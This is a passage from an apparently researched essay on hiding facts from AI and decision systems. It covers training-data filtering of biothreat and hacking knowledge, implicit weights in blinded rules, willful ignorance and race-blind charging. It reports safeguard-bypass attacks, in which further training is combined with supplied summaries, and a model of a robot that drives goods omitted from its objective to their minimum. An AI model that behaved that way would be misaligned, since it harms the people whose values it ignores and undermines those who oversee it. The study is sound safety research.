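When the test kept the models from comparing the possible answers, the filtered models scored no better than chance. The experimenters saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

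The team also tried mixing false information about biological threats into the training data. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and it often increased the filtered models' test scores. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better. Adding false information about a subject may therefore hide it less well than leaving the subject out.

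But the filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when someone gave it to them. They did well on 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers when the prompt included the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, reduced this ability. None of the safeguards withstood an attack that combined further training with supplying the relevant summary.

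This weakness can be useful to a company that runs a model on its own computers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could keep sensitive knowledge in a separate database and open it only to trusted users.

### Does filtering weaken as models grow?

Christiano expected hidden facts to become less secure as systems improve, but evidence from small models partly suggests the opposite. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep language models from learning medicine while still teaching them biology. In models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, they found that filtering out individual tokens worked better than removing whole documents.

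The measure of the effect was how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered model did. For the largest filtered model, this was about one seven-thousandth of the computation used to train it. When whole documents were removed, it was about one-thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. A plausible explanation is that larger models learn more from medical text, so they lose more without it.

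The results on further training are less encouraging, because larger filtered models needed less medical text, relative to their original training, to catch up with unfiltered ones. The experiment used models far smaller than today's leading systems and did not test whether a more capable model could infer the missing facts.

Although the filtered models lacked medical knowledge, a simple classifier could still use their internal states to separate medical from non-medical tokens. For the largest models, it did this almost as well as it did for unfiltered models. This helps developers who want a model to refuse medical questions, but it also means that a gap in a model's knowledge can be detectable, and a system able to search for information might try to fill it.

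A filter that misses one phrase in a thousand could still leave a model with quite a lot to learn from. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

A model may learn a fact that no document states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers trained a language model on the distances between an unnamed city and several known ones. The model then identified the city as Paris, with none of those distances in its prompt and without writing out its reasoning. Distances from three suitably placed cities are enough to fix a location on a map, so omitting the name "Paris" withheld very little information.

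*Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) found that models were poor at combining facts they had learned in training, even when those facts appeared next to each other in the training text. They did the same reasoning easily when the facts were in the prompt. This finding can be true alongside the result of the Paris experiment, which gave the model many clues to a single fact. But both studies used models that are now old, and a designer who relied on models being poor at combining facts would be depending on a weakness that developers are trying to fix.

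### Kimi K3.1 Pro

A more recent test involved a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in October 2026 as an upgrade of its open-weight model Kimi K3. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier 2026) reports that Moonshot had noticed its models getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach them hacking. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It removed both but kept its ordinary programming tasks.

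It then gave the model recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. For each one, the model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports these results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
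| Kimi K3 (the predecessor) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. Moonshot wanted only to avoid extending what freely available models could do, and by its own count a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%.

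The difference from *Deep Ignorance* probably has two causes. Moonshot built the new model on an existing one, so anything Kimi K3 already knew about security presumably remained. Exploiting a flaw also depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Someone who understands a program well can often work out how to break it, whereas the answer to a question about a particular virus may appear in only a few documents.

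### What carries over to moral tradeoffs

These experiments concern dangerous knowledge rather than moral tradeoffs, and they aimed to keep that knowledge from people who might misuse it. A designer who withholds a fact from dispatch software wants to keep the software itself from acting on it. Part of the designer's problem is easier, because no outsider is trying to retrain the software and the designer controls what it receives.

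Removing a subject from a model's training data cannot replace redacting individual cases, because the model can still use information in its prompt. A system that had never read anything about mayors could still give a patient priority for being a mayor if the file said that mayors come first. Redaction cannot replace removal from training either. If a patient's nationality is redacted, the model may still apply what it has learned about nationalities to any proxies that remain in the file.

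Filtering is less suited to hiding facts about people than facts about biological threats, because people appear in almost all of the training text, while biological threats and medicine take up a limited part of it. Removing every document that reveals something about what people want or how they treat each other would leave little beyond the abstract material of STEM AI. Predicting people also seems more like hacking than like recalling facts about a virus, since a model can do it by combining many general abilities.

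In earlier research, some models trained on data filtered to remove toxic text resisted certain attacks less well than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts but not for tendencies, such as rudeness, which a model can show without knowing anything in particular. Valuing some people's lives above others', a pattern Mazeika and colleagues measured with questionnaires, looks more like a tendency. If so, there may be no set of documents whose removal would reliably prevent it.

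### Which blinding could survive growing capability?

Greater capability helps a system to infer a hidden fact only if its inputs contain evidence of that fact. Write X for the fact and Z for everything the system has access to, including what it learned in training. The highest accuracy with which any system could guess the fact is then:

A* = E[ max_x P(X = x | Z) ]

When a fact about a person is hidden from a system, the highest accuracy the system can reach in guessing it is the probability that the best guess is correct, averaged over the possible inputs. A more capable system can get closer to this ceiling but can't exceed it without new information.

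If a coin toss decides which of two people a file calls "Person D", and nothing else in the file depends on the toss, no system can identify Person D with more than 50% accuracy. If the hidden fact is which of two equal groups a person belongs to, and the file contains a hundred independent proxies of the kind described earlier, the maximum accuracy is 98%. A weak model may score far below that, and its designers could mistake its lack of skill for successful blinding. A later model might then infer the trait from the same file. For general facts about how people think, the maximum accuracy is very high for any system trained on human writing, because so much of that writing is relevant to them.

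A safety measure that works only because a model is too weak to infer a hidden fact needs new tests with every upgrade. A designer can be more confident in a measure if the data contain too little information for any system to infer the fact reliably. Knowing this requires an argument about where the data came from, because a failed attempt to extract the fact shows only that the particular extractor failed.

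Christian and Mazor's tests of sycophancy, which labeled the parties to a quarrel with random letters, illustrate the distinction. No model can tell from the letter "D" which party is the user. But a model might recognize the user's style in one of the two accounts, and a better model would be more likely to do so. The user's identity is therefore secure only if both accounts are written in a neutral style.

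Christiano draws a similar contrast from cryptography between hiding a secret key and hiding the details of a protocol. A key is a random value that its owner can replace, whereas a protocol is a fixed procedure that an opponent can study for years. Cryptographers generally want a system to stay secure even if an opponent knows everything about it except the key.

A random fact about one case is like a cryptographic key, while general knowledge about people is like a protocol shared by every case. Suppose a hidden fact has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking in each case. Over 10,000 cases, a service that hides a different fact in each one can expect about ten leaks, each affecting a single case. A service that hides the same fact in every case has a greater than 99.99% chance of at least one leak, if the cases are independent. If the system remembers what it learns, the first leak affects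 every later case.

Even a random fact is safely hidden only as long as the system's inputs stay the same, and a more capable agent may find new inputs. For example, hiding which of two patients is the mayor could work with software of any ability if the medical data give no clue and the software can't look up the address.

Highly capable systems can infer most of the facts that designers want to hide from them. A car's sensors reveal how many people are present, and ordinary prose contains clues to race and sex. Identity is the best candidate for hiding, because a pulse or blood-sugar reading usually doesn't reveal who the patient is or who they are related to.

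## Is a factor the system cannot see still being decided?

Even when blinding works perfectly, the system's decisions affect people who differ in the withheld fact. Dispatch software with no access to patients' race still sends some share of its ambulances to Black patients, and a car that cannot count still hits either five people or one. Critics of blinding conclude that the designers have decided these matters anyway, whether or not they admit it. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

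- Every policy for distributing a benefit or a harm gives each person some chance of receiving it.
- A blinded policy does this too.
- The designers could have foreseen how those chances would vary with the withheld fact.
- So the designers have decided how the chances vary with that fact.

The first premise is hard to deny, since even a policy of never sending an ambulance gives each patient a probability of getting one, which is zero. The second follows from the first, because withholding a fact can change people's probabilities, but everyone still has some probability, even if it is zero.

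The third premise is true of only some systems. Anyone can look up how many people live in a district. The makers of the race-blind hospital software could have compared the costs of equally sick Black and white patients, as Obermeyer's team later did. But few designers could have predicted, before anyone tested it, that labelling a field "level 1" to "level 4" would make a language model favour one of two groups that its prompt never mentioned.

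The conclusion also needs the premise that people decide everything they could have foreseen, which is too strong. A council that opens a swimming pool can foresee that someone may drown there, but it has not decided that anyone should. A weaker and more plausible premise is that people are answerable for a foreseeable pattern if they could have chosen a different policy. The designers would then owe an explanation for the pattern, even if they never wanted it.

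### An ambulance depot for two districts

Suppose a city uses software to choose a site for an ambulance depot. The software minimizes the average response time over two districts without data on their populations, which are 90,000 and 10,000. Each district gets half the weight, so each resident of the small district counts nine times as much as a resident of the large one.

The table gives response times in minutes for three possible sites. It assumes that all residents are equally likely to need an ambulance.

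| Site | Large district | Small district | Average over districts | Average over residents | Slower district |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, in the large district | 6 | 16 | 11.0 | 7.0 | 16 |
| B, between the two | 9 | 12 | 10.5 | 9.3 | 12 |
| C, in the small district | 13 | 7 | 10.0 | 12.4 | 13 |

The software picks C. If it had averaged over residents, it would have picked A, and the average resident would have waited 5.4 minutes less.

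The number nine comes from the decision to average over districts and from where someone once drew a boundary, though nobody wrote it into the software. If the city had divided the large district into nine districts of 10,000 people, with the same response times, the same software would have picked A.

Withholding the populations does not settle where the depot goes, either. A rule that minimizes the slower district's response time doesn't use population, and it picks B. The designers therefore have to choose between blinded rules that put the depot in different places, which is good evidence that they are deciding something.

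Real planning models usually favour densely populated areas. *Fairness and Efficiency* adds two fairness criteria to them. One maximizes coverage in the least covered area, and the other reduces the differences between areas. Both criteria compare areas, so the result can depend on where the boundaries are drawn.

### How to read the weights off a rule

The relative importance that a rule in effect gives to different people, whether or not anyone chose it, is its implicit weight. If the objective is known, an auditor can calculate how much the score would change if one person's outcome improved by one unit, and then do the same for another person. The ratio of the two changes is the ratio of their weights. When a rule gives group g a total weight W and averages over its n members, each member's weight is:

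w_g = W_g / n_g

For the depot, this gives 0.5/90,000 and 0.5/10,000.

If only the decisions are known, the auditor can work out which weights would make them the best choices. Let r be the weight of a small-district resident relative to a large-district resident. Site C beats site B only if the small district's gain of 5 minutes outweighs the large district's loss of 4:

10,000 × 5 × r > 90,000 × 4, so r > 7.2

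Comparing C with A gives a looser limit of 7. A city that picks C is therefore acting as if each small-district resident counted more than 7.2 times as much. By a similar calculation, picking A is consistent with any r below 6.75, so it doesn't show that the city values all residents equally.

The weights also depend on how much each person could gain. If residents of the small district were nine times as likely to call an ambulance, the two districts would make the same number of calls, and weighting the districts equally would also weight every call equally.

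Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, developed a method that separates these two explanations. They applied it to PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty programme that ranked households by need. Write μ for a household's weight and Δ for how much the programme would benefit it. Ignoring errors, a ranking that puts household i ahead of household k implies:

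μ_i Δ_i > μ_k Δ_k

The researchers estimated the benefits from experimental data on consumption, child health and school attendance, then looked for the weights that best fitted the ranking. The best-fitting weight was 11.7% lower for Indigenous households than for others, so the ranking did not appear to favour them. They were more likely to get the programme, but they also benefited much more from it. The best-fitting weight was 5.7% higher for each additional person in a household.

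The method is limited by the analyst's choice of which traits and outcomes the weights may depend on. If a policymaker favours one race and the analyst leaves race out, the favouritism may look like a preference for some level of income. An auditor of a blinded system therefore needs the information that its designers withheld from it.

A rule with no explicit weights still has implicit ones. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026) compares a policy that moves 1,000 people from level 2 to level 3 of a scale with an equally expensive one that moves 1,500 people from level 8 to level 9. Counting the people helped favours the second policy. In the paper's UK survey, the median respondent's answers gave an improvement at level 2 twice as much weight as one at level 8. With that weighting, the first policy scores higher, by 100,000 points to 75,000. Someone who picks the second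 policy because it helps more people is acting as if a step up from level 2 were worth less than 1.5 times a step up from level 8.

Implicit weights need not form a consistent set of values. For example, *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies* (2021) shows that if people's weights rise with the tax they pay, there may be no objective that fits all the weights. An implicit weight describes what a rule does in particular choices, but it is weak evidence of what the rule's designers believe.

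### Missing from the inputs or from the objective

The city could leave population out of the software's inputs, its objective, or both. The next table shows which site the software picks in each case.

| | Objective averages over districts | Objective averages over residents |
|---|---|---|
| Software has the populations | C | A |
| Software lacks the populations | C | C, unless other data suggest that one district is larger |

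In the left column, giving the software the population figures changes nothing, because its objective doesn't depend on them. Someone who objects to site C would have to change the objective.

In the bottom right cell, the software's goal is to serve residents equally, but it has no information about where they live. If it treats the two districts as equally likely to be the larger one, it picks C by mistake. It would switch to A if street maps or past calls raised its estimate of the large district's share of residents above about 57%. A critic could correct the mistake just by supplying the figures.

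In the left column, the designers are responsible for choosing a standard that gives some residents more weight than others. In the right column, their standard gave residents equal weight, but they are responsible for withholding the information the software needed to meet it.

### What happens to goods that the objective omits

Leaving something out of an objective can be much worse than giving it the wrong weight. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about L goods and always prefers more of each. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only J of these goods, where J is smaller than L. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can produce more of one good only by giving up some of another.

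As long as an omitted good is above its minimum, the robot can raise its score by giving up a little of that good and using the freed resources to produce more of a good in its objective. So if the robot ever settles on a final state, every omitted good must be at its minimum. This requires no hostility, since omitted goods don't count toward the robot's score.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best mix is 5 of each, for a total of 20. But well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective. If none of the four can fall below zero, the system ends up with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement quality and none of the other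 two, for a total of 14.1. Starting from the best mix, it would destroy 10 units of diversity and well-being to gain about 4 units of revenue and engagement quality.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the damage can be unlimited. However low a level of welfare someone names, the robot will eventually push the person below it if two conditions hold:

- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. This is typical when each extra unit of a good is worth less than the last one or costs more.
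- At least one omitted good can fall far enough.

A system choosing among three depot sites is too limited for the theorem to matter much, since the worst it can do is pick the worst site. The theorem is more relevant to a system that can keep reallocating resources for years.

The theorem is about goods omitted from the objective, and a withheld fact usually isn't one of them. Withholding a label from a system is therefore much safer than leaving out the people it applies to. Software that isn't given the two districts' populations still has both response times in its objective, so it has a reason to keep both low. Race-blind dispatch software can likewise count every patient's survival. But if the software's map leaves out a village of 2,000 people, its objective doesn't include their response time, and it would allow any delay there to save one second elsewhere. A designer could cause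 the same neglect by deleting all calls made through an interpreter, on the grounds that language is a proxy for ethnicity.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is for the robot to keep every omitted good at its current level, so that any increase in its score is an improvement, although this is hard to guarantee for goods that nobody has listed. The second is for people to keep revising the objective so that it contains whatever matters most at the time. This works if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If it can waste resources without limit, the only safe option is to switch it off immediately. Revising the objective also requires someone to monitor the goods that the robot ignores.

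### Valuations in a car's perception

Designers can also set weights without realizing it, even in a part of the system that only seems to report facts. A self-driving car's camera software estimates how likely each part of an image is to show road, a person or something else. A rule then turns these probabilities into a single answer. Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022) point out in *What Should AI See?* that the usual rule, which picks the most probable answer, treats all mistakes as equally serious.

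They compare it with a rule that allows for the cost of each mistake. Let p(y | x) be the probability that image x shows y, and c(k, y) the cost of answering k when the truth is y. The rule picks the answer k with the lowest expected cost:

Σ_y c(k, y) p(y | x)

Suppose the software gives a probability of 51% to road and 49% to a person. If both mistakes have a loss of 1, answering "road" has an expected loss of 0.49 and answering "person" has one of 0.51, so the software reports an empty road. If overlooking a person is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the expected losses are 49 and 0.51, so the software reports a person. It then does so whenever the probability of a person is above about 1%. The car will brake for many people who aren't there, so someone has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable.

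Chan and colleagues used an online survey to decide how heavily the software should weigh different mistakes. In it, 520 people gave 5,045 answers about how serious various mistakes would be. They were randomly assigned to imagine being either a passenger in the car or someone outside it. The researchers then tested the resulting weightings on photographs of European streets and counted the people within the car's braking distance whom the software overlooked.

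| Who set the costs | Overlooked within braking distance at 50 km/h | Overlooked within braking distance at 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the usual rule) | 745 | 90 |
| Participants imagining themselves outside the car | 607 | 82 |
| Participants imagining themselves as passengers | 534 | 77 |

The passengers' costs reduced the share of the image area labelled as human that really was human from 88.2% to 85.0%.

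The order of the last two rows is surprising. Participants who imagined being outside the car rated mistaking a person for a drivable surface about six times as serious as the passengers did, but their ratings led the software to overlook more people. This happened because the software depends only on the ratios between ratings, and these participants also rated mistaking other things for people as more serious. Asking people for their values therefore doesn't guarantee that the system will act on them.

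The test covered only one camera-based method. Real cars combine several sensors, and the software that plans the car's path can compensate for some errors, so the counts do not predict accidents. But they show that leaving the costs unset has consequences. Chan and colleagues found no explicit mention of this problem in the recommendations on automated driving from German, European or international ethics commissions.

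### Effects that nobody aimed at

Defenders of blinding can accept all of this and reply that causing outcomes that follow a factor is morally different from using that factor as a reason. Suppose two city councils both put their depot at site C. One chooses it because many immigrants live in the large district and it wants them to wait longer, the other because it wants to treat districts equally. Response times are the same in both cities, but immigrants in the first have the additional complaint that the council used their background as a reason to harm them.

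Many moral philosophers accept some version of this distinction. The doctrine of double effect permits someone to cause a harm that they foresee but do not intend, if the harm is not their means to a good end and is not out of proportion to that end. The distinction also fits what people can control. A council can always avoid using race as a reason, even though its decisions will inevitably have unintended effects. Everyone can respect a right not to lose out because of one's race at the same time, whereas any distribution of ambulances will disappoint someone.

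This is a good reply to the charge that blinding achieves nothing. But the doctrine of double effect also requires the harm to be proportionate, and designers cannot judge that without finding out how large the harm is.

The system's ignorance doesn't show that its designers are innocent either. A council that withheld the populations because it knew this would favour the small district would be favouring that district deliberately, even though its software was not.

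### Lotteries

Another reply compares a blinded rule to a lottery. When several people have equally strong claims to something only one can have, drawing lots gives each a chance without anyone having to judge whose life matters more. It also prevents favouritism and bribery. If the city tosses a coin to decide between sites A and C, nobody has chosen which district will wait longer.

Someone has still chosen the odds. A coin toss gives each district an equal chance, and the average resident can expect to wait 9.7 minutes. A lottery weighted by population picks A nine times out of ten and lowers the expected wait to about 7.5 minutes. Taurek thought equal chances were right however many people were on each side, but that is a moral position, and using a coin does not remove the need to defend it.

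Most blinded rules also differ from lotteries because they give the same result every time. The depot software will always pick C, so the same 90,000 people will always lose. *Fairness over time in dynamic resource allocation with an application in Healthcare* proposes allocating ambulances so that the same people are not always at a disadvantage. If the city stationed its ambulance at A and C on alternate days, the average response time would be 9.5 minutes in the large district and 11.5 in the small one. Alternating would preserve much of what people value in a lottery, but the planners would need to keep track of who had waited longest.

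### Agreeing before anyone knows their place

A defender could also argue that people would have accepted the rule before knowing whether it would help or harm them. The German ethics commission made this argument for programming cars to reduce injuries in general.

Consent can justify unequal weights. The US Senate gives every state two seats, so a voter in a small state has far more influence than one in a large state. The rule is public, and the states that ratified the constitution knew roughly how large they were. If the residents of both districts voted for a rule that counts districts equally, knowing it would put the depot at C, they would have chosen the ninefold weight as much as the designers did.

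But imagined consent does not favour site C. Someone who wanted the shortest expected wait and was equally likely to be any of the 100,000 residents would choose A. The argument supports blinding better when people fear that a decision-maker will misuse a fact. A person who didn't know what race she would be might accept slightly less accurate dispatch software to avoid the risk of discrimination. How much accuracy she would give up depends on how large she thinks the dangers of discrimination and inaccurate dispatch are.

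Actual consent also requires information. People who agree to "equal treatment of districts" without knowing how many people live in each one have not agreed to give some residents nine times the weight of others.

### Choosing not to know

These replies assume that the designers are acting in good faith. But people sometimes avoid information because it would oblige them to behave better. The best-known evidence is a 2007 experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang, whose results Larson and Capra report in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2009). Each participant chose between option A, which gave them $6 and a stranger $1, and option B, which gave both $5. When participants knew these amounts, 74% chose B.

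In another version, a coin toss had determined whether the stranger's payments were as above or swapped, which would make option A better for both people. Participants could click a button to find out which, for free. *Willful ignorance in social decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that 44% chose without looking. Among all participants whose interests conflicted with the stranger's, only 37% chose B. Those who hadn't looked all took the $6.

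Larson and Capra wondered whether people had simply avoided an extra click. They repeated the experiment with paper folders, so that finding out took the same effort as not finding out, and made sure even the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what. The share choosing B fell from 78% to 22%, although the experiment had only 54 participants and half of them made no decision.

*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in experiments of this kind. When participants could easily obtain the information, 40% avoided it, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone received it automatically. Two members of the team argue in Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know* that this isn't only due to laziness or confusion. Participants who chose to find out were 7 points more likely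 to be altruistic than those who received the information automatically, which suggests that the more selfish participants had tended to stay ignorant.

The effect varies a great deal. Grossman and Hua report that the share of participants who stayed ignorant ranged from 16% to 73% across 14 studies, and that some experiments in Norway and some with donations found no effect. Some people stay ignorant only because they aren't paying attention. A few avoid information to make themselves behave better, for example by committing to help before checking what they will have to give up, although Grossman and Hua call this rare and fragile.

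Psychologists also disagree about why ignorance makes selfishness easier. Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024), in *What's moral wiggle room?*, argue that the original explanation confuses two possibilities. Ignorance may make it harder for others to hold a person accountable, or it may make selfish behaviour seem less inappropriate. Blinding could likewise make it harder for a regulator to prove that a company intended a racial gap, or lead the company's own staff to regard the gap as nobody's doing. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, which discusses racial discrimination, adds that people find it much easier to keep biased beliefs when all their peers share them. The members of a design team could easily share such beliefs.

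The experiments do not fit every blinded system. The city's planners can know the populations and withhold them only from the software, in which case they cannot use ignorance as an excuse. The experiments are more relevant to a company that never compares its system's results for different groups, especially if it suspects a gap and would have to spend money to fix it. American law treats some ignorance of this kind as equivalent to knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court described wilful blindness as believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it.

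An examiner who covers the names on exam papers also chooses not to know whose work she is marking, but she gains nothing from it and gives up the chance to favour her friends. Designers can show the same good faith by withholding a fact from the system while letting someone else check the outcomes.

### Who is answerable

If the designers could have foreseen a pattern and had an alternative, they are responsible for it, and so is anyone else who set the rule. In the depot case, the council may have set the rule by asking for equal treatment of districts. If a software company made averaging over districts the default and never told the council, the company is more responsible. An engineer who uses the standard rule in a car's perception software may not know that it contains a valuation, but her employer could have found out.

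Site C may still be the right choice. Designers who pick A are equally responsible for the 16-minute wait in the small district. A council could openly defend C by arguing that people in the small district have no hospital nearby, so a delay does them more harm. To refute that argument, a critic would need evidence about how delays affect each district and a view about how much each resident should count. People who disagree about how much each resident should count would still disagree if the software had the population figures.

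## Letting one part of a system see while another decides

A fact can be hidden from the software that makes a decision and still be available to others. An ambulance service could withhold patients' ethnicity from its dispatch software but let an auditor use it to check the results. The service could also have a separate program remove the fact from documents, change the software's objective so that altering the fact doesn't help achieve it, or decide openly how much the fact should count.

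### A blinded decider with an unblinded auditor

Suppose 600 callers turn out to have had an emergency, 300 from each of two ethnic groups, and the software ranked 60 of them too low. If 30 of those came from each group, the error rate is 10% in both. If all 60 came from one group, the rate is 20% in that group and zero in the other. The auditor can't tell these cases apart without information about who belongs to which group, so she needs the trait that the designers withheld. She can keep it in a separate file, link it to the decisions by case number and publish only the rates for each group.

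European data protection law generally forbids processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health but not age or sex. Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, made an exception for companies that develop high-risk AI systems, allowing them to use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Act's high-risk uses include emergency dispatch and patient triage.

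In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving more companies this permission. The EU's data protection bodies replied in January 2026 that the use of such data should remain strictly necessary, as National Law Review reports. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the final agreement reinstated that standard. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, deleted Article 10(5) and put its contents into a new Article 4a. Under the text in ai-act-law.eu's *Processing of special categories of personal data for bias detection and correction*, a company may use the data only if:

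- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be effective.
- It limits re-use of the data, pseudonymizes them and controls who has access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- It deletes them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- It records why it needed them.

Article 4a also covers companies that use high-risk systems without developing them, and companies that develop or use other AI systems. It does not require any of them to look for bias, so they can still choose not to know whether their systems are biased. Developers of high-risk systems must look for bias, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028.

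The ban on access by other parties suits an in-house auditor better than an independent one. On a strict reading, an outsider could check the company's method and totals but not receive the individual records.

### Measuring a gap without knowing anyone's group

Many organizations have no record of people's race. In the United States, some estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which uses a person's surname and address to calculate the probability that they belong to each racial group. In *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, Elzayn, Black and colleagues show how to use such probabilities to put limits on the gap between groups, provided the organization knows the true race of a small sample.

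Write f for the outcome, which is 1 if a patient gets the first ambulance and 0 if not, and b for the estimated probability that the patient belongs to group A. The gap between group A and everyone else has two simple estimates:

Weighted gap: Σbf / Σb − Σ(1 − b)f / Σ(1 − b)

Slope: Cov(f, b) / Var(b)

The weighted gap counts each patient partly in both groups. The slope is how steeply the outcome rises with b in a linear regression.

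For example, a city has two neighbourhoods with equal numbers of patients. Group A makes up 80% of patients in one and 20% in the other, and the neighbourhood is the only clue to a patient's group. The table shows how often patients get the first ambulance.

| Neighbourhood | Group A | Everyone else | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% group A | 60% | 55% | 59% |
| 20% group A | 50% | 45% | 46% |

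Across the city, 58% of group A and 47% of everyone else get the first ambulance, a gap of 11 points. An auditor who has only the last column would calculate a weighted gap of 7.8 points and a slope of 21.7, so the true gap lies between her estimates.

In this example, members of group A do better than their neighbours, and people of either group do better if they live in the mostly group A neighbourhood. Elzayn and colleagues prove that the true gap lies between the two estimates whenever these two relationships point the same way on average. If they point in opposite directions, both estimates are too high or both are too low. The auditor can use the sample with known race to check which case applies. On data about voters and criminal defendants, this method gave limits up to 5.5 times tighter than earlier methods.

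Data protection law would still apply to a European company that estimated people's ethnicity. Papageorgiou (2024) argues in *Proxy Fairness under the European Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act*, based on rulings of the European Court of Justice, that a surname or postcode can count as sensitive data if someone can infer ethnicity from it. She thinks the inferred ethnicity is also sensitive data, even when it is wrong.

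### Race-blind charging in California

In California, software reads information about race and a person makes the decision. Since January 2025, state law has required prosecutors to make a provisional decision in many cases before they learn the race of anyone involved.

*Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell et al., 2021) describes an early version. The software removed mentions of race, locations, people's names, and physical details such as hair colour from police reports. It also removed officers' names, because a prosecutor might remember where an officer worked. It inserted labels such as "Victim 1" so that the prosecutor could still follow who had done what. It left in each person's sex, which can affect whether a fight looks one-sided.

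A prosecutor read the redacted report and recorded a provisional decision. A day or two later, the same prosecutor saw the full file, including any photographs and video, and made the final decision. If it differed from the provisional one, the prosecutor had to explain why in writing.

The team measured leakage by testing how well models and one team member could tell whether a case had a Black suspect, scored by AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

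| Information available | AUC |
|---|---|
| Everything except the suspect's recorded race (model) | 0.92 |
| Redacted report and basic case details (model) | 0.75 |
| Redacted report and basic case details (person) | 0.65 to 0.70 |
| Alleged offence only (model) | 0.63 |

The last row is a useful baseline because a prosecutor has to know the alleged offence. The person did little better than this baseline, but the model found clues the redaction had missed. These clues would matter more if a language model were making the charging decisions.

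Redaction made no clear difference to who was charged. Prosecutors filed charges in 57% of the roughly 400 cases with a redacted review and 52% of the others. After adjusting for differences between the cases, the estimated odds of a charge with a redacted review were 0.9 times the odds without one, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 1.4. The office had shown little sign of racial bias beforehand, so redaction may have had little to correct.

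The second review changed much more. Prosecutors reversed 144 of 416 provisional decisions, about 35%, and the share of cases in which they favoured a charge fell from 68% to 57%. They had more evidence by then, so the reversals don't show that race influenced them. But the blinded decision took effect in only about two thirds of cases.

The *Draft Proposed Decision, Schedule for Comments, and Notice of Hearing* (2026) from California's Commission on State Mandates sets out the law's requirements. Prosecutors must redact direct indications of race from the police report's narrative, and record any change between the two decisions with the reason for it. Counties must also collect anonymized data on the results, including suspects' race. These records and data make an audit possible. In its *Decision* (2026), the commission approved local governments' claim for reimbursement of their costs.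 According to its case page, *Race-Blind Charging, 24-TC-07*, it issued proposed guidelines in November 2026.

Those costs have slowed the law's introduction. *Seven Months In, Race-Blind Charging Faces Test In Calif* (Poggio, 2025) reports that 34 of the state's 58 counties were using software from the Computational Policy Lab, which now uses one of OpenAI's language models for redaction. Prosecutors said they were spending about 20% more time on these cases. San Francisco had not started because it needed about $1.4 million. The San Bernardino County District Attorney built a separate system, partly because sending files to an outside academic institution did not appear to comply with data security laws.

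Poggio reports that some public defenders object to the whole approach. They argue that police already stop and arrest Black and Hispanic people more often, and that prosecutors should treat race as a mitigating factor. Redaction can stop race from adding further bias at the charging stage, but it cannot correct unequal arrests, and it would prevent prosecutors from treating race as mitigating in the first review.

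Better evidence may come from a randomized trial, also called *Blind Justice*, that Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023) registered with about 49,000 planned cases in five places. If redaction removed 90% of a 2.75-percentage-point racial gap in charging rates, the trial would have about an 81% chance of detecting the reduction. The registry lists no results.

The same arrangement could work for an AI decision-maker. A separate program would redact each file before the AI received it, so the system would not rely on a language model to redact its own prompt and then consult a blinded copy of itself.

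### Observing a fact without an incentive to change it

Some facts are too useful to withhold from an AI system. A system that recommends articles, for example, needs to know what its users like, but its designers may not want it to make users' tastes more predictable. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes an incentive to observe a fact from an incentive to control it. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to remove the incentive to control it.

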